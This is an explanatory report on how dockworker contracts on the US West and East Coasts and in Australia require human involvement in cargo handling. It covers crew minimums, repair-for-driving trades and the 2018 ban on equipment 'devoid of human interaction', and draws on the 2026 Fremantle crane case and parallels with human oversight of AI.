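# Human-involvement requirements under automation: dockworker contracts and what they show for AI oversight

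## Dock work, its contracts and the idea of required human involvement

In July 2026 the Federal Court of Australia found that a crane driver at the port of Fremantle who moved from the crane's cab to a desk in a nearby building, with software to assist, would still be operating the crane. Justice Banks-Smith (2026) therefore held, in *DP World (Fremantle) Ltd v Construction, Forestry and Maritime Employees Union*, that the employer did not have to enter the special negotiation that its agreement with the union reserves for automation.

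Dock work, or longshore work in American usage, means loading and unloading ships and handling cargo on the wharf. Until the late 1950s dockworkers carried boxes, bales and bundles by hand, according to CBS News' *What do dockworkers do, and which parts of the job are automated?* They now move standard containers with cranes and vehicles, and much of the job is driving machines and keeping records. Since 1960 unions and port employers have bargained over which of these tasks a person must still do. Many of the resulting clauses are human-involvement requirements, which are contract terms or legal rules that require a person to perform, control, approve or be consulted about a task. Lawmakers now write comparable rules for automated decisions, including those made by AI systems. Ports have a longer record of what happens to such rules once machines can do the work.

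### A container's path from ship to truck

Fremantle has four quay cranes, which move containers between ship and wharf. Each stands 50 metres high and can lift about 75 tonnes. Before a lift, general hands release the lashings and the twistlocks, the fittings that hold stacked containers together. The quay crane driver sits in a glass-floored cab 38 metres up, looks down at the container and works a joystick in each armrest. The driver uses the joysticks to lower a frame onto the container, lock it on, raise the container and carry it across to the wharf and, when necessary, to drive the whole crane along the quay. Each gang has two drivers, who swap about every two hours. The driver who is not in the cab guides the other by radio from the ship when something blocks the view.

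A foreman stands under the crane and supervises the gang. As each container lands, the foreman presses a button on a hand-held device to record which vehicle has taken it, and the terminal's software then assigns the container's place in the yard. Software also sets the unloading order, which the foreman checks, so computers were doing part of the decision-making well before anyone proposed remote cranes.

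A truck that never leaves the terminal carries the container to the yard, where a forklift driver stacks it. Many terminals use a yard crane and its operator instead. DP World, the company in the Fremantle case, has yard cranes on rubber tyres in Sydney. In Brisbane it has automated stacking cranes, which run on rails and stack containers mostly without a person operating them. A marine clerk records the cargo and plans where it goes in the terminal. Poor planning can leave a container at the bottom of a pile when a road haulier arrives to collect it. The yard operator loads the road truck, which then passes the exit checks and leaves. Mechanics maintain and repair all the machines, including the automated ones.

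### From the cab to no operator

Even cranes driven from a cab are partly automated. At Fremantle, limit switches already slow the hoist, sensors stop a crane before it hits another object, and the lift cuts out if the load is too heavy.

In remote operation, a person still drives the machine, but from a desk, using cameras and joysticks. Under DP World's plan, the crane stops if the driver lets go of the joysticks, as it does today. New software would steady the swing of the load, measure the gap between two short containers lifted together, correct for the lean of the ship and slow the container before it lands. The company's training manager, who has driven such a crane himself, told the court that the driver could override these functions.

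In exception handling, a person acts only when the automatic system stops or requests help. Stacking cranes commonly work this way. They do most of their cycle without human interaction, and someone drives them remotely as needed, according to Los Angeles Harbor Department's *Container Terminal Automation* (2014). The current US West Coast contract includes a job for this, the "automation clerk", who monitors automated equipment and resolves exceptions. UCLA Labor Center's *Automation and the Future of Dockwork* (2024) describes how driverless vehicles at Los Angeles and Long Beach displaced many drivers and created extra work for clerks, who now each oversee more vehicles.

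The last step is a machine with no operator. DP World's operations director at Fremantle knew of no quay crane anywhere that had reached it. A terminal may have machines at several of these stages at once, such as quay cranes with drivers and yard vehicles without them, so labels for whole terminals are unreliable. CBS News counts three "fully automated" terminals in the United States, all at Los Angeles and Long Beach. The UCLA Labor Center says the same three have "some degree of automation" and calls "full automation" a misnomer, since people still lash the containers, watch the vehicles and handle exceptions. The Harbor Department's definition is looser still, covering any terminal where some of the equipment no longer needs a person for its whole working cycle, even if a driver stays in the cab.

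### The parties and their agreements

On the US West Coast, the International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU) bargains with the Pacific Maritime Association (PMA), which represents shipping companies and terminal operators. A single agreement covers more than 20,000 workers at all 29 ports from San Diego to Bellingham. The PMA's *Contract Documents* lists separate parts of the agreement for longshore workers, clerks and foremen. Mechanics at Los Angeles and Long Beach also have their own supplement, which the PMA signed with their local branch of the union (Pacific Maritime Association, 2022). A new machine can therefore shift work from one group to another without any of it leaving the union, as happened with the drivers and the clerks.

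The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) negotiates contracts for East and Gulf Coast dockworkers with the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), the employers' group. A three-day strike in October 2024 ended in a tentative deal on wages that left automation unresolved.

The Maritime Union of Australia (MUA), a division of the Construction, Forestry and Maritime Employees Union, has an agreement with DP World at each of the company's four Australian container terminals. The agreements share a common part, which includes an appendix headed "Automation". In an earlier case about that appendix, the Federal Court of Australia noted that DP World had decided in late 2024 and early 2025 to go ahead with automation projects in Sydney, Melbourne and Brisbane. The union has lately begun to present port automation and AI as a single threat, according to The Maritime Executive's *Australian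 Dockers Push Back on Automation and AI on the Waterfront* (2026).

All of these are collective agreements, in which a union negotiates pay, hours and working rules for everyone in the jobs concerned, usually for a fixed term. The current West Coast agreement runs from 2022 to 2028. In Australia, an enterprise agreement takes effect once a majority of the voting employees accept it and the national workplace tribunal approves it, and it then binds those who voted against it. Its legal status is unusual, because courts treat it as an instrument with the force of law rather than as a contract or a statute.

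### How a dispute becomes a ruling

No agreement can name every future machine, so the parties work out much of its meaning through disputes. ILWU-PMA's *Pacific Coast Longshore Contract Document* (2022) sets out the West Coast procedure. A grievance, which is a complaint that someone has broken the agreement, normally starts on the job, when a union steward takes it to the foreman. If they cannot settle it, a union official and an employers' representative try. The case then goes to joint committees, first for the port and then for the wider area, on which the two sides have equal votes. If these deadlock, it goes to a panel of three arbitrators, one picked by the employers, one by the union, and a third who must have no previous tie to either side. A party that thinks the panel's decision conflicts with the agreement can appeal to a joint committee for the whole coast and, if that committee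 cannot agree, to the Coast Arbitrator, whose decision is final.

Disputes about labour-saving devices can skip the lower steps. The coast committee then meets within 72 hours, and the Coast Arbitrator hears the case within another 72 hours and decides it within 72 more.

The arbitrator's decision, or award, binds both sides. Arbitrators may only interpret and apply the agreement as written, and each award covers only the issue in dispute. The contract expressly denies precedential force only to interim rulings. These are quick oral decisions that a single arbitrator gives after an informal hearing, and they bind the parties for one ship on one occasion. Formal awards do get cited later, as in the Pacific Maritime Association's *PMA Summary Letter to Los Angeles Board of Harbor Commissioners* (2019), where the employers relied on several past rulings of the Coast Arbitrator to explain what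 the contract allowed. An award is thus weaker than a court precedent, but each side has reason to care about its wording as well as its result.

Disputes under DP World's Australian agreements also end in arbitration by an independent panel, but only if they concern changes that the automation appendix covers. The parties at Fremantle disagreed about whether the appendix covered theirs, and that question went to a judge.

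### Four things a requirement can protect

A manning clause protects headcount by fixing how many people an operation or machine must have. On the West Coast, for example, an employer may order one driver per crane plus one relief driver for every five cranes.

In the union sense, jurisdiction is a contractual claim that a kind of work belongs to the union's members, regardless of how many people do it. For example, the ILWU-PMA contract assigns longshore workers the operation of all machinery "now or hereafter used in moving cargo".

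A requirement can also protect a person's control over the action, so that somebody decides when and where the load moves and can stop it. Or it can protect the right to be consulted or the stronger right to refuse. West Coast employers must make every effort to discuss major changes with the union in advance. DP World must open talks at least nine months before a change under the automation appendix goes live, and must accept the panel's decision on any unresolved points about roles and rosters. Neither clause gives the union a veto over the machine itself.

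An employer can satisfy a requirement that fixes the crew per crane and still defeat one meant to protect the total amount of work, as DP World's plan to move crane drivers to desks at Fremantle shows. The company told the court that every crane would keep the same crew and rosters after the move. It also hoped for 1.6 more container moves an hour, and it projected savings from running fewer gangs, which would reduce casual workers' earnings.

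The same equipment would allow other arrangements, though these are hypothetical. If one union member sat at a desk in charge of all four cranes, the work would still belong to the union, but most of the jobs would be gone. Alternatively, every driver could stay while the software chose the path and landed the container, with the driver holding the joystick only to keep the crane moving. The union would keep its jobs and jurisdiction, but the drivers would lose control of the crane. With a desk in another country, a person would still fully control the crane, but Fremantle's dockworkers would lose the work. The union's lawyer asked DP World's operations director about an overseas desk, and he accepted that it was possible but said the company had no such plan. The UCLA Labor Center reports that the West Coast contract rules this out by requiring all remote work to take place on the dock.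 Where consultation is required, an employer can attend every meeting and hand over every document, then introduce the machine it had already chosen.

### Hollowing out, breach and surrender

A requirement is hollowed out when it stays in force on paper while the human role it protects shrinks or loses effect. If the driver holds a joystick while software does the driving, a rule meant to keep the driver in control has been hollowed out, but a rule meant only to protect the driver's job is working as intended. Similarly, the hours lost by the casual workers at Fremantle do not hollow out a rule about crew per crane, because such a rule never promised an amount of work. The lost hours would be evidence of hollowing out if the rule's purpose were to secure employment.

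The grievance procedure exists to deal with open breaches of the agreement, such as running a crane with too small a crew or putting an outsider at the controls. The hollowing out of a required job is harder to contest because the employer can show that it complies with the clause.

Unions also knowingly give up human tasks in exchange for other gains. In 2008 the ILWU accepted language confirming the employers' right to use automated equipment, and it gained the maintenance and repair work on that equipment at new terminals. The Coast Arbitrator later called this a "quid pro quo". The public source for that quotation is a letter in which the Pacific Maritime Association was arguing its own case, but both sides jointly appoint the arbitrator, and the current contract states that robotics will replace some equipment operators. The loss of driving jobs at an automated West Coast terminal is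 therefore not, on its own, evidence of hollowing out. It is less clear whether the union got what it bargained for. One labour representative told the UCLA Labor Center that the promised growth in mechanics' jobs was an "empty promise", because very few workers had managed to retrain as registered mechanics.

### Human in the loop

In writing on AI and automation, "human in the loop" means that an automated system's action needs a person's decision or approval. A remote crane that stops when the driver lets go comes close to this definition throughout the lift, although the driver steers the machine rather than just approving what it does. A stacking crane that runs until a fault stops it does not meet the definition for its ordinary moves, even with people on duty in the control room. Looser usage covers both cranes. The UCLA Labor Center quotes the anthropologist Nick Seaver, who advises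 anyone who cannot see the human in an automated workplace to "look for a bigger loop". In that sense, almost every system has a human in the loop. Being in the loop does not guarantee that a person pays attention. One person interviewed for the same study passed on accounts from crane operators who found it hard to concentrate when the machine did most of the job but still needed their input occasionally.

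## West Coast contract wording from 1960 to 2028

The ILWU and the PMA have repeatedly changed what their agreement protects. Before 1960, local working rules protected the number of people handling cargo. The 1960 agreement protected the income of men already in the industry. In 2002 the two sides reserved a list of functions for marine clerks, and in 2008 the union accepted repair work to replace driving jobs that robotics would eliminate. The agreement that runs to 2028 adds minimum crews for newly automated terminals and a penalty for employers who give the union's work to others.

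### Paid to stand by

Before 1960, West Coast working rules fixed the size of gangs and the weight of loads, and some of these rules kept people with little to do on the job. In some ports half the men in a ship's hold worked while the other half rested. Cargo that came by truck on a pallet often went onto the dock piece by piece, and longshoremen then rebuilt the load before it went to the ship.

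The current ILWU-PMA contract still has clauses against such practices. If someone other than a longshoreman drives a longshore crane, the gang may not include "witnesses" or "standbys", people paid to be present while someone else drives. Longshoremen may not rehandle palletised cargo on its way to the ship unless the employer tells them to. The general rule, in Section 15.2, is that no employer has to hire "unnecessary men".

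The standby rule protected jobs, as it was meant to, but it never kept a person involved in the task, because the standby worker had no part in moving the cargo. The union and the employers had arrived at this arrangement with ordinary cranes and hand labour, well before any machine could replace the driver.

### The 1960 bargain

The two sides removed these rules in stages. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1959) took effect on 10 August 1959, and the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement followed in October 1960. An employer who wants to keep a non-longshoreman in a disputed job can still rely on practices that existed between January and 10 August 1959.

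Under the 1960 agreement, the union gave up the restrictive rules. Employers could change methods, bring in machines and cut gangs to the size the work needed, as long as the job stayed safe and no individual was overloaded. In return, employers paid about $5 million a year into a fund for five and a half years. Histories of the agreement usually put the total at about $29 million, including a first payment of $1.5 million. The fund paid for early retirement and lump sums on leaving, and it guaranteed a minimum weekly income if machines reduced the work. Employers also promised not to lay off fully registered longshoremen because of the new methods. Casual workers and men with only limited registration received none of these guarantees.

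Unlike a gang size, this protection applied to individual workers. Each kept his place and income until he retired, after which nobody had to fill the place.

The exchange remains in Section 15 of the current contract. The union may not interfere with the employers' right "to utilize labor-saving devices". The employers must observe the contract's protections for safety and welfare and avoid "speedup", defined as "an onerous workload on the individual worker". Higher output from machines, better organisation or the removal of work restrictions does not count as speedup.

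The parties also kept some fixed crews, and one of these shows how a manning clause can come to cover less work without anyone breaking or repealing it. Section 10 sets a minimum gang for break-bulk cargo (cargo packed in separate pieces) of two men at the slings and four in the hold, plus deck men as required. If people handle the cargo piece by piece, the employer must add two men for unloading and four for loading. The clause is in force until 2028, but containers have replaced most of the cargo it applies to. For any method introduced after June 1972, employers instead propose a crew in a letter. If the two sides disagree, an arbitrator sets an interim crew for the first shift. Either side can then call an arbitrator to watch the work and give a formal decision.

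The income guarantees also lasted. The clerks' contract for 2002 to 2008 (Pacific Maritime Association, 2005) barred employers from reducing the registered workforce during the agreement except through "quits, deaths and retirements" and removal for cause. It also refers to a weekly pay guarantee of 38 hours for fully registered workers and 28 hours for those with limited registration. Employers committed between $20 million and $25 million a year to that guarantee under the 2002 agreement. Under the 2022 agreement, they committed $60 million for the first year and $50 million for each later year.

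### The 2002 technology framework

Computers changed the clerks' work before robots changed the drivers'. Under the older clauses, clerks kept any documentation work they had been doing on 1 July 1978, and if a computer terminal replaced a document, a clerk operated the terminal. In a 1984 letter, the parties confirmed that the purpose was to preserve "the traditional work of marine clerks". The clauses were much less clear about data that arrived electronically and that nobody needed to type in.

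In 2002 the union and the employers each brought proposals to the negotiations that both later called "dramatic in scope and consequence". They settled on principles instead of detailed rules because technology would differ from one terminal to the next. The resulting agreement, the Pacific Maritime Association's *ILWU/PMA Pacific Coast Longshore and Clerks' Agreement Memorandum of Understanding* (2002), gave employers the right to introduce technologies that affect marine clerks and to discontinue work assignments that became unnecessary as a result.

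Clerks received yard planning and rail planning work at every terminal the agreement covers, in exchange for "the Employers' right to introduce new technologies". Yard planning means "directing and executing the flow of cargo" and deciding exactly where it goes. It includes entering data and using computer programs, so an employer could not take the job away from clerks simply by computerizing it.

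A more general clause covers unforeseen work. If technology creates or modifies a task that is "functionally equivalent" to traditional clerks' work, a clerk must do it. Equivalence depends on what the task achieves. Employers also agreed that they may eliminate a job because a device saves the labour, but may not use the device to move the work to cheaper staff or a subcontractor.

The contract also specifies where the work is done. Each container terminal must have a control centre "within a dock or terminal", staffed by clerks. All cargo information that clerks need passes through it, and clerks make corrections there. Documentation work may not go to "non-clerks off dock". Without these rules, an employer could have kept every function on the list but moved it to an office in another state.

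The framework also removed a task that could have replaced the witness's. Where data are already available electronically, nobody has to key them in again unless the employer asks. A clerk who retyped a booking the shipping line had already sent would have been present in the process without adding anything to it. The union gave up that step but kept the work of correcting and confirming the data where operations require it.

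The contract guarantees every registered clerk who checks in at the dispatch hall clerk's work on five days out of seven, at the supervisors' rate of pay, until retirement. Later negotiations cannot reduce or remove this right. As in 1960, the guarantee ends when the person leaves, and the employers paid people to leave. Clerks and longshoremen aged 59½ or over, with at least 13 qualifying years, could retire early on an unreduced pension during two six-month windows. The stated purpose was to help them adjust to "the technology improvements negotiated in this contract". Over the six years, the maximum monthly pension for 35 years' service rose 58 per cent, from $3,325 to $5,250, and the basic hourly wage rose 11 per cent, from $27.68 to $30.68.

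The union can influence how an employer uses a new system but cannot block it, and the timetable favours the employer. The employer first talks to local union officials and then sends the union a "technology letter" describing the change and estimating how many people the work will need. The union has 14 days to reply, the employers have seven days to answer, and a joint committee then has 14 days to discuss staffing, training and workload. On the 35th day after the letter, the employer may switch the system on, even without an agreement. An arbitrator can rule afterwards, and the employer must then run the system as the ruling requires.

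The parties rewrote the opening statement of the clerks' contract to match. The stated intent had been to preserve the clerks' existing work, and is now to preserve it "except as described" in two clauses, one of which covers work that technology eliminates.

### Driving and repair in one contract

Section 1.5 of the ILWU-PMA longshore contract gives longshoremen the operation of all present and future machinery used to move cargo. Its wording is the same in the contracts that began in 2002, 2008 and 2022. The 2002 contract had no clause offsetting this. In Section 1.72 of the 2008 contract, however, the parties recognise that new technology, including robotic terminals, "necessarily displaces traditional longshore work and workers" and that robotics "will replace a certain number of equipment operators".

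Section 1.5 says that all machinery used to move cargo "shall be operated by longshoremen". Read alone, this could mean that every driverless vehicle needs a longshoreman to operate it. That reading is very hard to reconcile with Section 1.72, because the parties could not have expected robots to replace operators if every robot had to have one. The two sections are consistent if Section 1.5 determines who operates a machine that needs an operator, but not whether a machine needs one. It would then still cover a crane driven from a desk, but would apply to a self-driving vehicle only when a person takes over. Unlike the clerks' contract, the longshore contract still has its old opening statement, without exceptions, that the intent is to preserve existing work.

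The union gave up its claim that a person should control the machines, but kept a claim to work around them, through maintenance and repair. Under Section 1.72, repairing present and future cargo-handling equipment "shall constitute the functional equivalent" of the traditional work. Nearly the same phrase appears in 2002, where it is a test of whether a new task achieves what a clerk used to achieve. Repairing a vehicle does not achieve what driving one does, but in 2008 the parties agreed to treat the two as equivalent.

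The 2008 contract text entitles the union to more work than the 2002 text did. The 2002 contract let employers that had used outside mechanics since 1978 keep using them. The 2008 text drops that general exception for repair work and gives the union the repair work at all new terminals, including relocated ones and those that a new operator takes over after a vacancy. It also covers the installation, removal and cleaning of new equipment such as cameras that read container numbers. The union's share of installation work before a system goes into service depends on each employer's past practice and excludes operating systems, servers and terminal infrastructure.

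The parties replaced the general exception with a list of "red-circled" terminals where the ILWU has no claim to some or all of the repair work. The updated 2022 list has 18 entries in Oakland, Long Beach, Los Angeles, Tacoma and Seattle. Under Section 1.81, new technology at such a terminal does not displace the existing repair workforce unless the terminal's owner or tenant decides otherwise. A fully red-circled terminal that bought driverless vehicles could therefore take work from ILWU drivers without giving the union the repair jobs that Section 1.72 offers in exchange.

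Section 1.74, a ban on "subterfuge" that also dates from 2008, forbids PMA members and their affiliates to evade their maintenance and repair obligations. To prevent one kind of evasion, it counts a carrier's containers and truck trailers as a PMA member's own while they are on a dock, if the carrier and the member are under common control. No similar ban covers the operation of machines. An employer who kept a driver at the controls in name only would not breach Section 1.74, though the union could still argue that longshoremen were no longer operating the machine as Section 1.5 requires.

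### Crews for automated terminals

The parties signed the current agreement on 29 June 2023, with effect from July 2022. A letter attached to the Pacific Maritime Association's *ILWU/PMA Pacific Coast Longshore and Clerks' Agreement Memorandum of Understanding* (2022) sets minimum crews for terminals that introduce automated equipment. Some of its main numbers follow.

| Job | Minimum | Rises with |
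|---|---|---|
| Quay crane drivers | Two per crane | Cranes in use |
| Remote crane operators | Two per console, called a "set"; two sets each for ship, rail and truck-gate work; two more sets when at least two of these run together | Kinds of work under way |
| Yard tractor drivers for trains | Eight per rail crane, up to 48 | Rail cranes in use |
| Automation clerks | One per ship, one for rail, one for the yard, and two more when the terminal receives or delivers cargo | Ships and kinds of work |
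| Yard planners | Two, plus one for ship work and one for rail work | Kinds of work under way |
| Mechanics | One per quay or rail crane, one per two automated stacking cranes or straddle carriers, one per four automated guided vehicles | Machines at the terminal |

Every quay crane keeps a full crew of drivers, larger than the contract's general option of one driver per crane with shared relief. The minimum number of remote operators and automation clerks depends mostly on what kind of work is going on. A terminal with one ship, a train, the yard and the truck gate all active needs five automation clerks, even if it doubles its fleet of driverless machines. The letter sets no limit on how many machines or alarms one clerk may have to watch, though the union could bring up the workload under the 2002 framework, which lists "onerous work conditions" among the subjects for discussion.

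The mechanics' formula shows the scale of the exchange made in 2008. A hypothetical terminal with ten quay cranes, four rail cranes, 50 automated stacking cranes and 60 automated guided vehicles would need at least 54 mechanics. The formula requires one mechanic for every four guided vehicles, while four ordinary yard tractors in use on two shifts a day need eight drivers, before any allowance for relief. The formula sets a minimum, and a terminal may need more mechanics. Even so, the parties did not aim to replace driving jobs one for one.

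A question-and-answer document signed by both sides further weakens the mechanics' minimum. The minimum is a total across all shifts from Monday to Friday, so it does not set how many mechanics are on duty at any time. Employers may still use layoffs to go below it if cargo volumes fall.

Another answer in the letter limits where the crew minimums apply. It leaves existing local crew agreements unchanged at four terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach (TraPac, Long Beach Container Terminal, APM Terminals and Total Terminals International), even if they expand their use of automated equipment. The table therefore applies to terminals that automate later, and the record of the existing ones cannot show whether its numbers work.

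Two other terms are outright prohibitions. Nobody may operate cargo-handling equipment remotely from off the dock, and remote operators may run only equipment at their own terminal, so an employer cannot pool operators from several terminals in one control room, even on a dock. Longshoremen fit and remove the locking cones between containers under the cranes, and in a separate letter the parties agreed that no employer will introduce machines for this work to displace them. That ban lasts only for the term of the agreement and is a rare case in which the union kept a specific machine out altogether.

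The letter's rule for artificial intelligence is much weaker. The parties repeated that they must discuss and address under the agreement any new method based on technological change, "including the introduction of artificial intelligence". AI therefore goes through the existing procedures, with the same 35-day limit where it affects clerks.

### Losing the right to automate

The 2022 agreement also added a penalty for employers who violate the rules on assigning work. Since 2008, Section 1.76 had required employers to assign work as the contract and any arbitration award direct, and to defend that assignment in legal proceedings. Under the new Section 1.762, an employer who violates either requirement cannot introduce new technology at any terminal it operates or uses on the coast until it corrects the violation. Until then, it also cannot hire more "steady" workers, who work regularly for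 one company instead of taking jobs through the dispatch hall. Disputes follow the same 72-hour timetable as those about labour-saving devices.

An ordinary remedy such as back pay can become a cost of doing business. This penalty may well be the strongest enforcement term in the agreement, because it threatens the projects a modernising employer wants most, and a breach at one small terminal could stop them at all the others. However, the penalty is triggered by assigning work to the wrong people, so an employer who removes every driver commits no violation if it assigns the remaining work to ILWU members and hires the minimum crews. The penalty also changes nothing at red-circled terminals, where Section 1.762 expressly preserves the exceptions for repair work.

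The parties also strengthened the repair side of the bargain. Section 1.77 requires employers to "preserve all work of the ILWU" by training its members in maintenance and repair. A further letter commits the parties to set up advanced training programmes in Northern California and the Pacific Northwest within a year of ratification, modelled on those already used at Los Angeles and Long Beach. These terms address a complaint the UCLA Labor Center recorded, that very few workers had managed to retrain as registered mechanics. They also suggest that the transfer from driving to repair had not happened by itself in the 14 years after 2008.

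### Exchange or hollowing out

Employers describe this history as a series of trades that the union entered knowingly. Pacific Maritime Association's *Technology Automation Fact Sheet 5* (2025) argues this mainly by quoting the contract, including the sentences on robotics from Section 1.72. The signed texts support much of this account. The 2002 framework uses the words "in exchange for" and ties the pension increases to the loss of clerks' work. In Pacific Maritime Association's *Letter of Understanding* (2008), written to the union's president, the union "restated its support" for new terminals and the development of technologies. The Coast Arbitrator also described the 2008 terms as a quid pro quo.

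The Pacific Maritime Association's *PMA-ILWU Contract* quotes Section 15.1 with an ellipsis, so that the employers' right to use labour-saving devices runs straight on into "removal of work restrictions". The omitted words include the employers' duty to observe the protections for safety and welfare and to avoid speedup. In the full text, "removal of work restrictions" is part of the definition of speedup, not one of the employers' rights. The employers still have the right to automate, but the contract attaches these conditions to it.

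Union officials have objected less to the bargain than to how employers carried it out. Ray Familathe, then the ILWU's international vice president, said that terminal operators had hired an "explosion" of management superintendents since the 2002 contract, and that they were doing technology work that belonged to marine clerks, according to IHS Markit. In 1981 the PMA's president had already written to member companies about union complaints that superintendents were doing longshoremen's and clerks' jobs, and reminded them that the contract forbade this. The 2002 framework left room for the problem to return, because it gives planning to clerks but also protects management's practice of directing supervisors. If Familathe was right about the facts, the employers had breached the agreement, and an arbitrator could correct that. Arbitrators have since decided several disputes over which tasks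 these clauses cover.

For drivers, the exchange reading is stronger. The union signed a text saying that robotics would replace operators, and it received repair work, later with minimum numbers and a penalty. It may have made a poor bargain, particularly at the red-circled terminals, but it could see what it was giving up.

Yard planning is harder to classify. In 2002 clerks gained the job of deciding exactly where cargo goes. The 2022 letter guarantees two to four yard planners on a shift when cargo moves through the automated area. It also gives clerks the job of maintaining, under management's direction, the "parameters" for "expert decking", the part of the terminal's software that chooses where each container is stacked. Adjusting the settings for thousands of containers could give clerks more influence over the yard than placing containers one at a time, if they have real discretion.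 If a manager dictates the settings, the letter still guarantees the planners' jobs, but management and its software make the decision that the union bargained for in 2002.

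## East and Gulf Coast contract wording and the ban on full automation

In 2008 the ILWU accepted that robots would replace some of its equipment operators. The ILA had mostly taken the same approach, giving up human tasks in return for money and job security, until 2018. That year it got USMX, which represents East and Gulf Coast employers, to promise not to use equipment "devoid of human interaction". Read literally, this ban rules out very little. The ILA and USMX have since added narrower clauses about particular machines that protect more work than the ban does.

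### Royalties, gangs and guaranteed income

Containers let shippers pack cargo away from the pier, using workers outside the ILA. In December 1959 the ILA and New York's port employers agreed to arbitrate their differences over this. The resulting Stein Award of November 1960 is still an appendix to USMX and ILA's *Master Contract* for 2024 to 2030. The award imposed a payment on every container that non-ILA workers loaded or emptied away from the pier. The rate rose with the share of the ship's space fitted for containers, from 35 cents a ton on a conventional ship to a dollar a ton on one with more than 40 per cent. From October 1961 either side could seek a new rate if the effect of containers on employment had changed.

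These payments are known as container royalties. Two more, each of a dollar a ton, followed in 1971 and 1977. The royalties continue today, supplementing wages and paying for health care. A royalty compensates workers for a task they no longer do, so it does not keep a person involved in the task. The ILA also won rules reserving some container packing for its members, and the US Supreme Court considered those rules in 1980 and 1985.

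Gangs shrank on similar terms. The 1964 settlement let employers reduce New York's general cargo gang from 20 men to 17 in stages. In exchange, regular dockworkers received a guaranteed annual income of at least 1,600 hours' pay, even if there was less work. The next settlement raised the guarantee to 2,080 hours, a full working year. Along the whole coast, container gangs lost two more workers in October 1996 and another in October 1998, but employers could not take these cuts from the drivers or crane operators. The current contract keeps the smaller gangs, requires one checker (a clerk who tallies cargo) for each, and leaves most other crew numbers to local bargaining.

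USMX and ILA's *Master Contract* for 2012 to 2018 still had no ban on automation. In its technology article, the parties recognised that automation made the ILA "more competitive" and its employers better able to provide continued employment. ILA members were to fill all jobs that technology created. Displaced workers had their wages and benefits protected for up to 40 hours a week if they had worked at least 1,200 hours in the previous year, and for up to 35 hours a week if they had worked 1,000 to 1,199. In return, they had to be available for other jobs in the port. If the two sides could not agree on a new technology within 90 days, the dispute went to a two-person panel and then to binding arbitration.

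### The 2018 technology article

The East Coast already had automated yard cranes by then. The first semi-automated terminal in North America opened in Virginia in 2007, according to Fortune (2018). Talks on the next contract broke off in December 2017 because the parties could not agree on where semi-automation ended and full automation began (Bonney, 2017, *ILA-USMX contract talks break off over automation*).

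In the *USMX-ILA Master Contract Memorandum of Settlement* (2018), signed on 25 September 2018, USMX and the ILA replaced the master contract's whole technology article. Employers could not develop "fully-automated terminals" or use "fully-automated equipment" for the six years of the contract. The parties defined "fully-automated" as "machinery/equipment devoid of human interaction", wording that was new to the master contract.

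They did not define semi-automated equipment, but an employer could not introduce it until both sides had agreed on "workforce protections and staffing levels". The two sides had to work out how many positions the change would affect, what the workers would earn, and how those workers would get similar hours in remaining or new jobs. The ILA gave up the article's weekly guarantee for displaced workers in exchange for a say over each new machine.

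The strength of that say depended on what happened in a deadlock. Local negotiators had 90 days, a joint technology committee had another 30, and four of its members then had 30 more. If they failed, an "industry advisor" joined the four, and the five had 15 days to resolve everything. The article named two experienced mediators for this role, but it included no voting rule for the five and no procedure if they failed to agree. Since semi-automated equipment could not be introduced "until both parties agree", the union could argue that it had a veto. But Dennis Daggett, the union's executive vice president, told members that the procedure would ensure "a prompt and final resolution of all issues", according to FreightWaves' *ILA*. His description implies that the advisor could settle a dispute.

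### Five ways to run a crane

"Devoid" means completely without, so a machine falls outside the definition if a person interacts with it at all. The parties did not specify a minimum amount of interaction, what kind counts, or whether to judge the machine by each lift or by its operation over months.

A crane that one person drives, whether from the cab or from a desk, is not devoid of human interaction.

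The ban also allows one operator to run several cranes, even though that may eliminate most of the jobs. The parties knew about this arrangement, which is used at Bayonne, New Jersey. Yard cranes there travel part of their path with no human input, and union members lift and place the containers by video. The employer can therefore assign several cranes to each person, according to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*. Dennis Daggett wrote in a December 2024 essay, quoted by Recycling Today, that "95 percent of the work" of rail-mounted yard cranes was fully automated. By his figure, a human share of 5 percent was enough to keep a crane outside the ban.

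The wording is unclear about a crane that people step in to control only when an exception occurs. People will interact with such a crane many times over a month, but not on a normal lift. The 2018 definition describes "machinery/equipment" rather than individual lifts, so a literal reading favours the employer and permits the crane.

The hardest case is a crane that a person can stop but not otherwise control. If somebody occasionally presses the stop button, the crane is not literally "devoid of" human interaction. If nobody ever presses it, the employer would have to argue that the ability to intervene is enough. An arbitrator would have good reason to reject that argument, because emergency stops are standard on industrial machinery and the ban would then cover almost nothing. Counting repair as interaction would have the same effect, since mechanics work on every driverless machine.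 When Congress wanted repair to count, it said so expressly, limiting a federal grant programme for zero-emission port equipment to equipment that is "human-operated or human-maintained", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Port Automation and Payroll Fraud*.

People on both sides of the industry take the ban to be stricter than its wording. Labor Notes described it as keeping out terminals like the one at Long Beach, where driverless trucks and cranes replace operators. Matt Leech, chief executive of the terminal operator Ports America, said it meant "literally no robots doing the work", according to Lloyd's List (2025). Both assume that a person must take part in the ordinary movement of containers, which the definition does not require. The negotiators probably did intend this, and their intent would give an arbitrator grounds to forbid a crane that needs people only for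 exceptions. But clerks still resolve exceptions at even the most automated Californian terminals, so an employer could argue that the machines there are not devoid of human interaction.

The ban on fully automated terminals adds little, since even the most automated ones still need people on the dock.

The Los Angeles Harbor Department's 2014 definition shows how a few words can change which terminals count as automated. It classes a terminal as automated if at least some of its container-handling equipment operates "without direct human interaction for 100% of the duty cycle". The duty cycle is the machine's full sequence of work, such as collecting a container, carrying it and setting it down. The department seems to have meant equipment that needs a person for less than 100 per cent of the cycle, though the wording most naturally means that the equipment must complete the whole cycle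 alone. The department also counts some cranes with drivers in the cab, and it lists Norfolk, Virginia, whose stacking cranes do only most of their cycle alone.

Norfolk was therefore automated by the port's definition but not fully automated by the ILA's. A ban using the port's words, read strictly, would have covered cranes that need people only for exceptions, because they complete their normal cycles alone. Because of the word "direct", an employer could not have counted the work of planners or mechanics as human involvement. The ban would still have allowed Bayonne's cranes, since people there lift and place the containers. Read in the department's looser sense, the same words would have banned Bayonne's cranes too.

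### The truck gate at Mobile

The first big public dispute over the definition concerned a truck gate at Mobile, Alabama. On 10 June 2024 the ILA (2024) cancelled the next day's talks on a new master contract, saying it had discovered that APM Terminals and its sister company Maersk Line were using an "Auto Gate" there to process trucks without ILA labour. The union called this "a clear violation" of the agreement. APM Terminals rejected the charge, according to S&P Global (2024).

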